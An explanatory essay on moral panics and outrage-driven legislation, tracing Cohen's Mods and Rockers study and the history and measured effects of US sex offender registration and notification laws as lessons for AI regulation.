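# How moral panic shapes AI safety laws and whether they work: lessons from sex offender registries

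## What a moral panic is and how to tell one from justified alarm

A moral panic is a wave of public alarm about a person, group or thing that people see as a threat to society's values, in which the reaction exceeds the measurable harm. The sociologist Stanley Cohen gave the term its standard meaning in 1972. It is now common in newspapers and politics, where people mostly use it to dismiss other people's alarm. Many panics have no lasting effect, but others lead to an outrage-driven law, a statute that legislators pass quickly after a publicised case and justify mainly by that case. Does such a law reduce the harm that prompted it?

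The best evidence comes from the United States, where attacks on several children led legislators to make people convicted of sex offences register with the police. Megan's Law and similar laws then made the registers public, and researchers have had about thirty years to study the results. Since 2024 legislators have also passed a series of laws on artificial intelligence (AI), some of them after a publicised case, and people already disagree over whether the alarm behind those laws is a panic. Whether the reaction is out of proportion to the harm is a separate question from whether the law reduces the harm, though the two are easy to confuse.

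### From incident to law

Cohen (1972) developed the idea in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* from a small event. Over a cold, wet Easter weekend in 1964, crowds of bored teenagers gathered in Clacton, a resort on England's east coast. Some scuffled and threw stones, a few broke windows and wrecked beach huts, and one boy fired a starting pistol. Police arrested 97 people. Of the 24 who were charged, about one in ten faced a charge involving violence, and one case concerned a sevenpenny ice cream. The local authority put the damage at £513.

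Press coverage comes next in Cohen's sequence. On the Monday, every national newspaper except *The Times* led with Clacton. The *Daily Telegraph*'s headline was "Day of Terror by Scooter Groups". Reporters exaggerated (one overturned boat became "boats") and predicted more trouble at the next holiday. They also turned words and clothes into symbols, so that "Mod", which had been the name of a style of dress, came to mean a delinquent. The Mods, who rode scooters, and their rivals the Rockers, who rode motorbikes, became what Cohen called folk devils, groups that the public sees as embodying the threat.

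Campaigners, whom sociologists call moral entrepreneurs, then press for a new rule or harsher use of an old one. Cohen interviewed one of them, a hotel owner to whom he gave the pseudonym Geoffrey Blake. Blake wrote to the officials of his resort, placed an advertisement and drew about 400 people to a public meeting, where the most popular proposal was to bring back birching as a punishment. In Cohen's account, such a campaign needs more than anger to succeed. It must appeal to a value that people already hold, and include someone who has power or can reach those who do.

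In a moral panic, experts, or people the press treats as experts, diagnose the problem, and their diagnosis influences the remedy. In 1964 vicars, psychiatrists, headmasters and disc jockeys all offered diagnoses. A popular theory among magistrates and politicians was that the offenders were rich youngsters whom ordinary fines would not deter. But the Clacton offenders had on average 15 shillings each, three-quarters of a pound, for the whole weekend.

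The law followed within four months. In April the Home Secretary, Henry Brooke, told Parliament that some reports of Clacton were greatly exaggerated and existing penalties for vandalism were adequate. Further disturbances at Whitsun, in May, changed his mind. The Malicious Damage Bill had its second reading on 23 June and its third on 2 July, and took effect on 31 July, in time for the August holiday. Two members for seaside towns pointed out during the debate that there had been very little damage. Brooke said he wanted the bill to reassure the public. Cohen concluded that Parliament had aimed at vandalism because everyone could condemn it, although residents and visitors had mostly suffered nuisance and, at times, fear.

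In the last stage, the original trouble disappears, fades from view or gets worse. The Mods and Rockers had almost vanished from public attention within a few years, but the new rules, which Cohen thought mostly ritual and not clearly effective, remained. In *On the concept of moral panic*, the sociologist David Garland (2008) argues that panics "create effects and leave a legacy", and that in the United States repeated alarms over alcohol, the sex trade and drugs built up agencies and powers that ordinary politics would not have produced.

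Cohen's findings from one case may not generalise. He also believed that the public reaction made the behaviour worse by teaching young people to see themselves as warring camps, but thirty years later he called his account of that effect the book's weakest link. *Moral Panic Analysis* (Critcher, 2008) notes that the effect was hard to prove. The pattern Cohen described in the public reaction has held up better. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), a legal scholar's case against special laws for new technology, finds a similar pattern of wonder, fear and regulation from the printing press onwards.

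### Five criteria and three explanations

Describing a moral panic in stages does not establish which episodes count as one. For that, most later writers use five criteria that the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda set out in 1994. Concern means that people are measurably more anxious than before about some conduct. Hostility is directed at those they hold responsible. Consensus means wide though not total agreement that the threat is real and serious. Disproportionality is the gap between the size of the reaction and the size of the harm. Volatility means that a panic flares up suddenly and can fade as fast.

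Garland thinks the list leaves out two things that Cohen had in mind. One is moral soul-searching about what the country has become. The other is the belief that the conduct is a symptom of a larger problem. After a spate of fatal shootings in London in 2007, a Conservative spokesman, Alan Duncan, went from discussing gun crime to binge drinking, asthma, the British failure to learn languages and a shortage of organ donors.

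Only one of the five criteria, disproportionality, separates a panic from justified alarm. A country with a real epidemic or terrorist campaign will also show concern and hostility and largely agree about the danger, and it may well stop talking about the danger once it passes. The gravity of a crime does not determine whether a panic starts either. In April 1993 a group of white youths in London stabbed Stephen Lawrence, a black 18-year-old, to death, and the police failed to bring the known suspects to trial. Cohen argued that years of publicity never became a full panic because the police were too powerful to serve as folk devils, much of the public did not identify with the victim, and people did not agree that the racism in question ran through society at large.

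Goode and Ben-Yehuda also sorted explanations of panics into three kinds. On the grassroots view, newspapers and politicians voice a fear that is already widespread. On the elite-engineered view, a powerful group starts or feeds the alarm to draw attention away from its own difficulties. *Policing the Crisis* (1978), by the British theorist Stuart Hall and his colleagues, similarly argues that a state in crisis used the fear of "mugging", or street robbery, to win support for tougher policing. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) describes AI companies' own executives as such a group. On the interest-group view, panics start lower down, with police forces, professional bodies, campaigners and the press, each of which has something to gain.

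Clacton fits more than one of these views. Residents were truly annoyed, and hoteliers had a trade to protect. The hoteliers first announced a catastrophe, then complained that the press had overdone it once they saw that the news might frighten off visitors. Garland, following the criminologist Paul Rock, criticizes the grassroots view more generally because writers often assume a deep public anxiety without showing that it existed before the outcry.

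### Why alarm can outrun the risk

Sensible people misjudge the size of a danger partly because of the availability heuristic, which leads them to rate an event as more likely when examples come easily to mind. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) adds a social mechanism. In an availability cascade, people adopt a belief about a risk partly because others seem to hold it, and they adjust what they say in public to stay on good terms with those around them. Each person who expresses the belief then makes it seem better founded to the next.

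Alarm can spread through a whole town on very little evidence. Suppose a new danger is equally likely to be serious or not, and each resident has one private piece of evidence that points the right way two times in three. Residents speak in turn, and each hears everyone before. The first two have alarming evidence and voice alarm. The third has reassuring evidence, but two alarming reports against one reassuring one still leave odds of two to one that the danger is serious, so the third, reasoning correctly, also voices alarm. Later residents are in the same position, so a thousand people can end up voicing alarm based on the evidence of the first two.

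If the danger is minor, the chance that the first two residents both have misleading evidence is one in nine. If it is serious, the chance that both have alarming evidence is four in nine. Such an outcry is therefore four times as likely when the danger is serious, which makes it some evidence of danger, but far weaker evidence than a thousand voices suggest. Social pressure also makes alarm seem more common than it is. If 60 people in 100 are alarmed and 40 are doubtful, but half of the doubters keep quiet, a listener hears 60 alarmed voices out of 80, so a majority of 60 per cent sounds like 75 per cent.

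Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for activists who try to set off cascades, and acknowledge that such campaigns sometimes do good. A cascade can spread a true alarm that officials would rather ignore.

The other mechanism is probability neglect, Sunstein's term for reacting to how dreadful an outcome is while ignoring how likely it is. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) reports two experiments. In one, people said what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the cancer was described vividly, the amount did not vary even though the risk varied tenfold. In the other, people said how much they would want to be paid to face a painful but harmless electric shock, and the amount was the same whether the chance of the shock was 1 per cent or 100 per cent.

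If each resident of a city of a million people would pay $50 to eliminate a cancer risk, whatever its size, a city that followed their wishes would spend $50 million. At a risk of one in 100,000, that would prevent ten cases, at $5 million a case. At one in a million, it would prevent a single case. Sunstein and Zeckhauser argue that governments behave in the same way under public pressure, citing shark attacks, terrorism, the buried chemical waste at Love Canal in New York State and the scare over Alar, a chemical that growers used on apples. Their claim about governments rests on these examples and is less secure than the experimental findings about individuals.

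The two mechanisms need different remedies. Accurate figures, if people trust them, can correct a cascade, because the mistake is in the estimate of the risk. Figures do much less against probability neglect. Someone who would pay the same to avoid a risk of one in 100,000 as a risk of one in a million will not be reassured to learn that the lower figure is correct. Cohen noticed this long before experiments showed it, writing that public talk about sexual abuse and street crime "strongly resists the language of probabilities".

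### The quarrel over the word

All of this assumes that someone can measure the harm and compare the reaction with it. When Hall and his colleagues called the reaction to mugging a panic, the criminologist P. J. Waddington disputed both their analysis of the robbery statistics and their judgement of what response violent crime deserves, as Garland recounts of the 1986 reply. Better statistics could settle the dispute about robbery rates, but not how angry people ought to be about a mugging. Some critics go further, and the Prague political scientist Ondřej Slačálek concludes in *Morální panika a její kritici* ("Moral panic and its critics") that science cannot judge whether a reaction is proportionate.

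The term also draws a political objection, because people rarely call their own alarm a panic, and others can use the word to dismiss a complaint without looking into it. Jock Young, perhaps the first writer to use the phrase in print, later helped found a school of criminology that insisted on taking crime seriously, in reaction to colleagues who blamed every report of rising crime on media scares. The historian Philip Jenkins, who had spent a decade debunking such scares, set out to do the same for child pornography on the internet but found that the material was common and worse than he had supposed. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, several leading scholars of panics declined to use the term for the reaction, although they thought it fitted the model in most respects. Garland's explanation is that the term seemed indecent with so many dead, which would mean that whether a reaction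 gets called a panic depends partly on tact.

Cohen took up these objections in the introduction to the 2002 edition. He conceded a tension between insisting on a standard of measurement and admitting that people construct that standard. He also denied that calling something a moral panic means that it never happened. Under-reaction troubled him at least as much as over-reaction. For years, staff and officials in British children's homes met reports of serious abuse with disbelief and cover-up, and he thought that the world's indifference to massacres and torture called for something like a panic. But he still insisted on checking claims. If about 200 people a year enter a country on false asylum claims, he said, a newspaper that describes the country as flooded with bogus asylum seekers is wrong, and elementary social science is enough to show it. Goode defends the concept similarly, citing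 the LSD scare of the 1960s, in which the anecdotes were sensational and some of the claims were false.

A modest but workable reply to the critics is to compare like harms and state the measure used. An observer can compare claims about a harm with the most reliable count of that harm, or compare the harm with others of the same kind that attract less notice. Cohen's own text contains two such comparisons. In one, Margate, another resort, lost fifty deckchairs over the Whitsun weekend of 1964, but it lost nearly as many on an ordinary holiday weekend.

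Whether an alarm looks like a panic can depend on the measure used, so the measure should be stated. During the London alarm of 2007, police figures showed murder and gun crime falling, which made the outcry look like a panic. But murders in Britain had risen over the previous two decades, and young working-class men were the most frequent victims. Two people may therefore agree on the facts even if one says "panic" because of last year's figures and the other says "crisis" because of the twenty-year trend.

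This method cannot rank moral wrongs that differ in kind, and it is of little use for a harm that has not happened yet, because there are no cases to count. In those situations, it may not yet be possible to tell whether the alarm is out of proportion, and that uncertainty does not show that the alarm is either a panic or justified.

### What would make such a law effective

Whether an alarm was a panic does not determine whether the resulting law works. Legislators can pass a useful law out of fear or a useless one after calmly weighing excellent evidence. A law is effective if it reduces the harm it targets, compared with what would have happened without it, and its burdens are known.

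A law's target harm is the harm that justified it. For a sex offender registry, that harm is new sex offences, which can't be measured by counting names on the register or arrests for failing to sign it. Reassurance, which Brooke wanted in 1964, would need its own measure, such as surveys of fear, because a law can reassure people without reducing the harm.

The burden of a law includes money, police time and its effects on people. In the crackdown on the Mods and Rockers, two juveniles spent eleven days in Lewes Prison awaiting a hearing, where the court fined them £5 each.

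A post-enactment evaluation studies whether a law did what its makers intended. Its reliability depends on how well it estimates what would have happened without the law, which is the hard part. Suppose a state records 1,000 offences in the year before a new statute and 800 in the year after. If offences in similar states without the statute fell from 1,000 to 820 over the same period, the best estimate is that the law prevented about 20 offences and that most of the fall would have happened anyway.

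Geoffrey Blake's resort shows how easily people can skip this step. Before the Whitsun holiday of 1966, his committee obtained forms to enrol fifty special constables, and the weekend passed quietly. Cohen, who went there to watch, doubted that the constables had anything to do with it, because hardly any young people had turned up. The resort had considerable disturbances that August.

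## How single crimes became registry laws

American registry laws have two parts, registration and notification, which began more than forty years apart. Registration requires convicted sex offenders to give the police their address and other details. Notification makes those details public, by website, leaflet or meeting. The law professor Wayne Logan, in *Sex Offender Registration and Notification*, dates registration to the 1930s, when some towns and cities began requiring people convicted of any felony to register with the police. In 1947 California set up the first statewide register for sex offenders alone. Only the police used it, and few other states created one over the next four decades.

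Logan does not connect California's register with any one crime. The register dates from a longer alarm about "sexual psychopaths", during which states also passed laws to confine them in hospitals. In 1950 the criminologist Edwin Sutherland listed the beliefs behind those laws, including that these offenders cannot control their impulses and keep committing serious sex crimes all their lives. He judged the whole list "either false or questionable", according to Sloan's *Sex Offender Registry* (2016).

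### Five laws in sixteen years

From 1990 onwards, each major step came with a child's case attached.

| Law | Crime | Time from crime to statute | How it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington's Community Protection Act, 1990 | Attack on a seven-year-old boy in Tacoma, 1989 | 9 months | Unanimously, after a governor's task force |
| Jacob Wetterling Act, 1994 (federal) | Abduction of Jacob Wetterling, 11, in Minnesota, 1989 | Nearly 5 years | Inside a large crime bill: 235–195 in the House, 61–38 in the Senate |
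| New Jersey's Megan's Law, 1994 | Murder of Megan Kanka, 7, 1994 | 3 months | As an emergency in the Assembly, without committee hearings |
| Megan's Law, 1996 (federal) | The same | Nearly 22 months | 418–0 in the House, no recorded vote in the Senate |
| Adam Walsh Act, 2006 (federal) | Abduction and murder of Adam Walsh, 6, in Florida, 1981 | 25 years | No recorded vote on the final text in either chamber |

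The Tacoma attacker was a sex offender the state had recently released. Washington responded by passing the first American law that let police notify residents about such offenders.

The Wetterling Act made registration national. Congress could not order the states to keep registers, so it threatened to withhold 10 per cent of their federal crime-fighting money if they had none by September 1997. Offenders had to confirm their address for at least ten years, and the police could release the information when they thought it necessary. Congress named the Act after Jacob while he was still missing, so nobody knew whether a register would have led the police to his kidnapper. The man who confessed in 2016 had no sex-offence conviction at the time of the abduction, so no register would have listed him.

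Megan Kanka's murder fits the remedy far better. On 29 July 1994 a man who lived across the street lured her into his house by promising to show her a puppy, then raped and killed her. He had two earlier convictions for sex offences, and his two housemates also had convictions. Megan's parents knew none of this, and her mother said that Megan would be alive if they had. A registration bill was before the state legislature 17 days after the murder, according to the New Jersey State Library's *Sex offenders* (2014). The library's *Megan's Law* (2014) dates the bill with her name to 12 September. Two years later, Justice Garibaldi of the state's Supreme Court counted eleven bills that New Jersey had enacted by the end of October 1994, including one on confining dangerous offenders in hospital after their sentences.

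But a case that fits a remedy well may be unusual. Logan cites a New York study in which 96 per cent of sex crime arrests were of people with no earlier sex crime conviction, so notification could not have warned anybody about them.

Dick Zimmer, the New Jersey congressman who wrote the federal Megan's Law, explained that it would change one word of the 1994 Act, so that police "shall" rather than "may" release information about an offender. Only a minority of states required disclosure at the time, and some police forces were reluctant to disclose. The House took up the bill on 7 May 1996 under a procedure that allowed forty minutes of debate and no floor amendments. The Congressional Record (1996) shows how little crime figures mattered in that debate. Bill McCollum, who managed the bill, acknowledged that crime had fallen for four years running but called the falls "little blips". He then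 said that violent crime had risen by more than 500 per cent in about thirty years, although the rates he had just quoted, a little under 200 crimes per 100,000 people and roughly 700, give a rise of about 250 per cent. Nobody corrected him in the exchanges that followed. President Clinton signed the bill on 17 May.

For a decade before the Adam Walsh Act, states wrote their own rules about whom to list and for how long. Congress replaced these with three tiers based on the crime of conviction. People in the lowest tier register for 15 years and confirm their details every year, those in the middle tier for 25 years and every six months, and those in the top tier for life and every three months. The Act also brought some juveniles onto the registers and made failure to register a federal crime. Its text honours Adam's parents on the 25th anniversary of his abduction. Many states objected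 to the cost or to registering juveniles, and Zgoba and Mitchell (2021), in *The effectiveness of Sex Offender Registration and Notification*, counted only 17 that had put the Act into effect.

### How a case gets through a legislature

Most terrible crimes do not lead to a new law. The political scientist Thomas Birkland uses the term "focusing event" for a sudden, fairly rare and harmful incident that the public and officials learn about at almost the same time. Officials have no time to manage the news, and campaigners who were already asking for a change now have an example that everyone knows.

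Producing a bill takes more than an example. John Kingdon, another political scientist, argued that problems, proposed solutions and political moods develop separately, and that a "policy window" opens when somebody manages to join the three. Windows close quickly because attention moves on, so legislators have a reason to use a solution that already exists. These conditions were in place in the summer of 1994. Megan's murder was the problem, Washington's notification law was a solution that had been in force for four years, and a crime bill was already moving through Congress in an election year. Zimmer told the House that the bill's notification clause had been gutted in negotiations that summer, and that he and several colleagues had fought to restore it.

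Both ideas explain past laws more easily than they predict which crime will produce the next one. One test is to look at where the bills came from. In *What's in a Name?* (2020), Fanarraga examined all 47 federal laws she could find from 1990 to 2019 that were named after a victim and aimed to prevent the same harm. For 26 of them, she found an earlier failed bill with the same or very similar content and no victim's name. Three of the proposals were older than the crime or death they came to commemorate. Republicans in Congress had introduced six versions of a bill to make harm to a fetus a separate federal crime, starting in 1999. In 2003, after Laci Peterson was murdered while eight months pregnant, a seventh version carried her name and that of her unborn son, and it became law in 11 months.

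Fanarraga concludes that legislators mostly use victims to pass what they already wanted, and the Peterson case supports this. Her claim that a name makes a bill more likely to pass is weaker, because she studied only bills that became law and so has no count of named bills that failed. One of her own examples suggests there were some. Congress rejected or ignored several bills on online pharmacies before anyone attached the name of Ryan Haight, an 18-year-old who died after buying painkillers on the internet, and passing one with his name on it still took several more attempts. The named laws also took longer to pass, averaging 286 days from introduction to enactment, compared with 213 for all laws. Almost five years usually passed before a victim's name first appeared in a bill, so Megan's case, at 13 days, was exceptional.

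Fanarraga finds that the years with the most victim-named laws were all election years. This is poor evidence of electioneering, because Congress passes most of its laws in the second year of its two-year term, which is always an election year.

The political risk of voting no is easier to see in the 1996 debate. John Conyers, the senior Democrat on the committee, told the House that a federal court had already found a similar provision unconstitutional because it added to the punishment of people already sentenced. He thought Congress might have to revisit the matter, and he called the threat to state funding coercive. He still supported the bill, saying, "I hope that it will do some good." Logan explains such behaviour by arguing that few politicians want to look soft on the most despised group of offenders, and that a child's name on the bill makes it even harder to oppose.

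Most bills never reach a vote, so members can often avoid that choice. In *Sex Offender Management Strategies*, a chapter written for the US Justice Department, Lobanov-Rostovsky reports that legislators in 44 states introduced 1,500 bills about sex offenders in 2007 and 2008, and that 275 became law. That is still about six new laws per state in two years, although every state already had laws on the subject.

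### Does the name change anyone's mind?

*The power of victim narrative* (2026), by the psychologist Krystia Reed and colleagues, describes three experiments on whether a victim's name and story raise public support for a bill. More than 670 people read a proposed bill and voted for or against it. Some read the bill with a victim's name and story, and others read the same bill without them. Support was higher with the name and story. In the third experiment, the researchers varied the name and the story separately, and only the story made a difference.

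It is less clear why the story increases support. A UTEP press release, *Why Laws Named After Tragedies Win Public Support* (2026), presents sympathy as a key factor. Sympathy seemed to account for the extra support in the second experiment. In the third, the story increased both sympathy and support, but sympathy did not explain the added support.

An earlier experiment by the criminologist Kelly Socia gave a somewhat different answer. Socia asked 1,000 American adults about a proposed law against distracted driving, showing each of them one of nine versions. One version had no victim's name, and the other eight varied the victim's age, race and gender. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, naming the law raised support overall, with the highest support for laws named after African American women or children and the lowest for those named after white women. Perhaps a name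 that indicates the victim's age and race works as a very short story, which would reconcile the two sets of results. *Manipulating public law favorability* (Jones, 2013), a smaller survey of students at a Scottish university, found that they rated evocative titles slightly higher than technical ones.

Press coverage and family campaigning probably explain legislators' choice of names better than voter appeal does. Socia's results suggest that names chosen to appeal to voters would include those of many African American victims, but Fanarraga found that 47 of the 63 people the federal laws were named after were white. Victims or their relatives had lobbied in 71 per cent of cases. Adam Walsh's father, John, set up the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and later presented *America's Most Wanted* on television.

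None of these experiments involved legislators, and the public hardly needed persuading about Megan's Law. The name may have more influence on legislators who have doubts and would have to explain a no vote to constituents.

### "Frightening and high"

In the 1996 debate Charles Schumer, then a New York congressman, told the House that released offenders were extremely likely to commit the same or a similar crime again, but he gave no number. A figure of 80 per cent later reached the Supreme Court, and *Frightening and High* (Ellman and Ellman, 2015) traced it to its source.

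In 1986 *Psychology Today* published an article about a counselling programme for sex offenders in an Oregon prison. Robert Freeman-Longo, who ran the programme, co-wrote the article. It said that as many as 80 per cent of untreated sex offenders reoffend and that the rate was lower for men who completed the programme, but gave no reference for either claim. Two years later a handbook for prison staff repeated the 80 per cent figure and cited the article. The Justice Department published the handbook, with a notice that the views were those of its authors.

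In 2002 Solicitor General Ted Olson cited the handbook in the federal government's brief to the Supreme Court in *McKune v. Lile*. The case concerned a Kansas prisoner who refused to list his past sexual offences for a treatment programme. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, said that the reoffending rate for untreated offenders "has been estimated to be as high as 80%" and called the risk "frightening and high".

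A year later the Court heard a challenge to Alaska's registry from two men convicted before the law was passed. The US Constitution forbids retroactive punishment, so the Court had to decide whether registration was a punishment or a safety measure. In *Smith v. Doe* (2003), Kennedy, now writing for a majority of five, ruled that it was a safety measure, and a sixth justice agreed with the result. Kennedy left out the words "untreated" and "estimated", which he had used in his earlier opinion. Citing that opinion, he wrote that the risk sex offenders pose "is 'frightening and high'".

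By 2015 the phrase had appeared in 91 judicial opinions and in briefs in 101 cases. Iowa's Supreme Court upheld limits on where offenders may live, saying that "numerous authorities" had recognised the risk, but it cited only Kennedy. This is an availability cascade among judges. Freeman-Longo later wrote that registration laws might do more harm than good.

A second slogan has a similar history. Olson's brief in the Alaska case quoted a claim from a Justice Department publication that sex offenders are "the least likely to be cured" and "the most likely to reoffend". The publication was a collection of conference speeches, and the words came from Florence Shapiro, a Texas state senator, who introduced them with "I like to say". In 2006, the text of a California ballot measure that barred offenders from living in many areas attributed the same words to a Justice Department report.

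Recidivism, measured by new arrests, charges or convictions, is much lower than 80 per cent. The largest analysis that Ellman and Ellman cite combined 21 studies of nearly 8,000 offenders and grouped them by a standard risk score. In the high-risk group, about 20 per cent had a new sex offence on record within five years and 32 per cent within fifteen. In the low-risk group, the rates were about 2.5 per cent within five years and 5 per cent within fifteen. The rate for the middle group was 6.7 per cent within five years.

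Many sex offences never reach the police, so the true rates are higher than the recorded ones. But more than nine in ten reoffenders in the low-risk and middle groups, which made up about three-quarters of the sample, would have had to escape detection for those groups to have a true five-year rate of 80 per cent. The gap is less extreme only for the high-risk group, and Kennedy's phrase covered everybody on the register.

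Kennedy did have one better source, government statistics showing that convicted sex offenders were more likely than other former prisoners to be arrested for a new rape or sexual assault. A later Justice Department study of prisoners released in 1994 found the same pattern, with 5.3 per cent of sex offenders arrested for a sex crime within three years, against 1.3 per cent of the others. But the study covered 9,691 sex offenders and 262,420 others, so those arrested included about 500 sex offenders and about 3,400 other former prisoners, whom a register would not have listed. A Canadian study that Ellman and Ellman cite found almost no difference, with rates of 3.7 per cent for sex offenders and 3.2 per cent for others.

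The 80 per cent figure helped protect the registries, and the harsher rules that followed, from legal challenge. It did not create the registries, since all fifty states had them before *McKune*. It probably did not decide the Alaska case either, because the Court asked only whether the legislature's method was reasonable and said it need not be the best available.

### Daniel's Law

In December 2003 a stranger abducted 13-year-old Daniel Morcombe from a bus stop on the Sunshine Coast in Queensland, Australia, and murdered him. In 2014 a jury convicted the killer, who already had convictions for attacks on boys. Daniel's parents, Bruce and Denise, have campaigned for child safety since the murder. In 2025 Queensland introduced Daniel's Law, which includes a public register of child sex offenders.

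Tasmania's government then introduced a bill with the same name but narrower notification. A parent or carer could ask the police whether a person with regular, unsupervised access to a child was a registered offender. The police could also publish the details of offenders who failed to report. The right to ask could not have helped Daniel, because the man at the bus stop had no regular access to him.

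On 5 October 2026 a parliamentary inquiry recommended that the government withdraw the bill and draft a new one. The Queenslander's *Pushback over 'Daniel's Law' identifying sex offenders* (2026) reports its reasons. The inquiry warned that a parent told that someone is not on the register may wrongly conclude that the person is safe, and that the scheme could strengthen the myth that most offenders are strangers. It also feared that exposure would lead to vigilante attacks and leave offenders without work or stable housing, which could make them more likely to reoffend. It questioned how the bill treated people who had offended as children, and warned that sex workers with children in their care could be put on the register after a work-related conviction. The chair, Labor MP Ella Haddad, said the scheme as drafted would put children at further risk.

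Felix Ellis, the police minister who introduced the bill, replied that delay was not in the public interest. He pointed to wide consultation and similar laws in other states, but promised to work with other parties on the bill's balance. Bruce Morcombe was disappointed but did not reject the findings. He said the family wanted the law to be balanced and right, but "it's still got to have an element of teeth".

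## What registry laws did to crime and to the people listed

The Tasmanian inquiry feared that a public register would make some offenders more likely to reoffend, while the bill's supporters expected it to keep children safer. American researchers have tested both expectations. A registry can reduce crime by helping police watch and catch known offenders, or by helping neighbours avoid them. It can also deter people who are not on it from committing crimes that would put them there. The sponsors of Megan's Law argued for it mainly as protection against known offenders, but such protection can prevent only the share of sex crime that known offenders commit.

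### The most a perfect registry could prevent

*Does a Watched Pot Boil?* (Sandler, Freeman and Socia, 2008), the New York study that Logan cites, found that over 95 per cent of sex-offence arrests were of first-time offenders. Even a registry that listed every convicted sex offender for life and stopped all of them from reoffending would therefore prevent at most 50 of every 1,000 arrests. A registry that cut reoffending by a fifth would prevent at most 10, or 1 per cent.

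Zgoba and Mitchell cite official statistics of about 500,000 sexual assaults a year in the United States, so if New York's 5 per cent share held nationally, a perfect registry would still prevent up to 25,000 a year. The share is higher among some offenders. In a study of 136 Massachusetts offenders with the old label of "sexual psychopath", 27 per cent already had a conviction that would have put them on the state's register before their latest sex crime. Megan Kanka's killer had such a record too, so the case that did most to promote notification was of the kind a registry can help with most.

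The calculation uses arrests, and many offences never lead to one. If people with a record were better than others at escaping arrest, the true ceiling would be above 5 per cent. *How Public Registries Obscure Sexual Recidivism Risk* (Hanson, Marquez Alcala and Prescott, 2025) cites some evidence that the police detect people with a record more often, which would put the ceiling below 5 per cent.

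The low limit on how many offences a registry could prevent also makes its effect on known offenders hard to detect. According to CCJRNH's *Registerable Sex Offense Arrest Counts*, a page from an advocacy group, the New York data covered 170,000 offences over 21 years, or about 8,100 a year. A one per cent fall would be 81 offences, but a yearly count of 8,100 typically moves by about 90 through chance alone. A study of statewide totals would therefore probably miss a modest fall in reoffending.

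That limit does not apply to laws that deter people who have no conviction. A law that discouraged one in ten of them from offending would prevent 95 of the 1,000 arrests, almost twice as many as the perfect registry.

### Police registers and public registers

Prescott and Rockoff (2011) estimated the effects of registration and notification separately in *Do Sex Offender Registration and Notification Laws Affect Criminal Behavior?* They used police reports of about 328,000 sex offences in 15 states. Most of the reports recorded how the victim knew the offender. The states introduced their laws at different times, so they could compare places that had a law with places that did not yet have one.

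Many states passed these laws in haste after one or two gruesome cases, while sex offence rates were falling, so the date of a law probably had little to do with local crime. This made the comparison fairer, because a fall in crime after a law was less likely to be a return to normal after a rise. But the dates were hard to establish. Prescott and Rockoff compared theirs with those in three earlier studies, and all four agreed on the exact day that registration began in only 12 of 51 jurisdictions. For Utah, the earlier studies gave 1984, 1987 and 1996, although the state's first general register took effect in 1983. A study that dates a registry too late counts years with a registry as years without one, which makes any effect harder to detect.

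The states also differed in how many people they registered at the start. Michigan's register was empty when its law took effect in 1995, because the law covered only people convicted or released from that day on. Massachusetts included convictions going back to 1981, and its register began in 1996 with nearly 8,000 names. While a register is empty, any effect of a new notification law must come from people who are not on it. If the effect changes as the register grows, the likely reason is a change in how registered people behave.

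The average area had 9.17 reported sex offences a year and about 16 registered offenders for every 10,000 people. A police register with nobody on it had no measurable effect, but each additional registrant per 10,000 people was associated with about 0.1 fewer offences a year, a fall of roughly 1 per cent. Notification was associated with 1.17 fewer offences, a fall of 12.8 per cent, when the register was empty, but each additional registrant shrank that reduction by 0.082 offences. The reduction disappears at about 14 registrants per 10,000 people, fewer than the average area had.

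The table gives Prescott and Rockoff's estimates for typical cases. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least that far from zero if the law had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Policy | Registrants per 10,000 people | Change in yearly sex offences per 10,000 people | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police registration alone | 16 | −1.21 | 0.07 |
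| Adding notification, small register | 4.7 | −0.78 | 0.02 |
| Adding notification, average register | 16 | +0.14 | 0.65 |
| Both laws, average register | 16 | −1.06 | 0.11 |

Their explanation uses a model in which a person weighs the appeal of a crime against the chance and severity of punishment and the difficulty of reaching a victim. A police register raises the chance of punishment for the people on it, especially if they attack someone nearby, because the police will think of them first. Public notification makes punishment more severe for everyone else, because a conviction would also bring exposure and perhaps the loss of a job, home and friends. People already on a public register have suffered most of that loss, so a new offence adds little to it and obeying the law has become less rewarding.

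The figures on victims fit this account. As police registers grew, offences against neighbours and acquaintances fell. Offences against relatives, partners and friends fell by less, and that fall may have been due to chance. Offences by strangers did not measurably change, so registered offenders do not seem to have turned to strangers instead. As public registers grew, offences against neighbours and acquaintances rose in much the same proportion as offences against relatives and strangers. They should have fallen if notification had helped people avoid offenders living nearby.

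Prescott and Rockoff ran the same analysis on six crimes that registries should barely affect, including car theft, fraud and forgery. Only two of the 24 estimates were statistically significant, about what chance would produce, and neither matched the pattern for sex offences. The results also held when they left out each state in turn.

Prescott and Rockoff could not see whether a registered offender had committed any particular crime, so they inferred registered offenders' behaviour from how crime changed as registers grew. They also had to estimate the size of the registers for many of the months studied. Registers grow steadily, so their effect is hard to separate from any other slow change in a state. When Prescott and Rockoff allowed each state its own trend, the deterrent effect of notification fell by more than half, to 0.51 offences per 10,000 people, and was only marginally significant.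 The estimate that crime rises as public registers grow held up better. Their data include only crimes that reached the police, and they could not fully rule out that the laws changed how willing victims were to report.

There is also evidence of deterrence from South Carolina, which began registration in 1995. In a talk published by the US Justice Department's research agency, the National Institute of Justice, a researcher reported that arrests of first-time sex offenders then fell by 10 to 11 per cent, or about three crimes a month. Arrests for assault and robbery did not fall in the same way, and the later online register had no similar effect. These results only partly support Prescott and Rockoff, who found that the deterrence came from publicity.

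In New York, Sandler and his colleagues compared arrest rates before and after the state's registration law and found no effect on first-time offenders, repeat offenders, rapists or child molesters. This is weak evidence about repeat offenders, who are so few that a modest effect on them would barely change statewide figures. It is stronger evidence against deterrence, because a 10 per cent fall in first offences would have meant nearly 800 fewer arrests a year. But the New York and South Carolina findings each come from a single state, where some other change in the same years could have produced an effect or concealed one.

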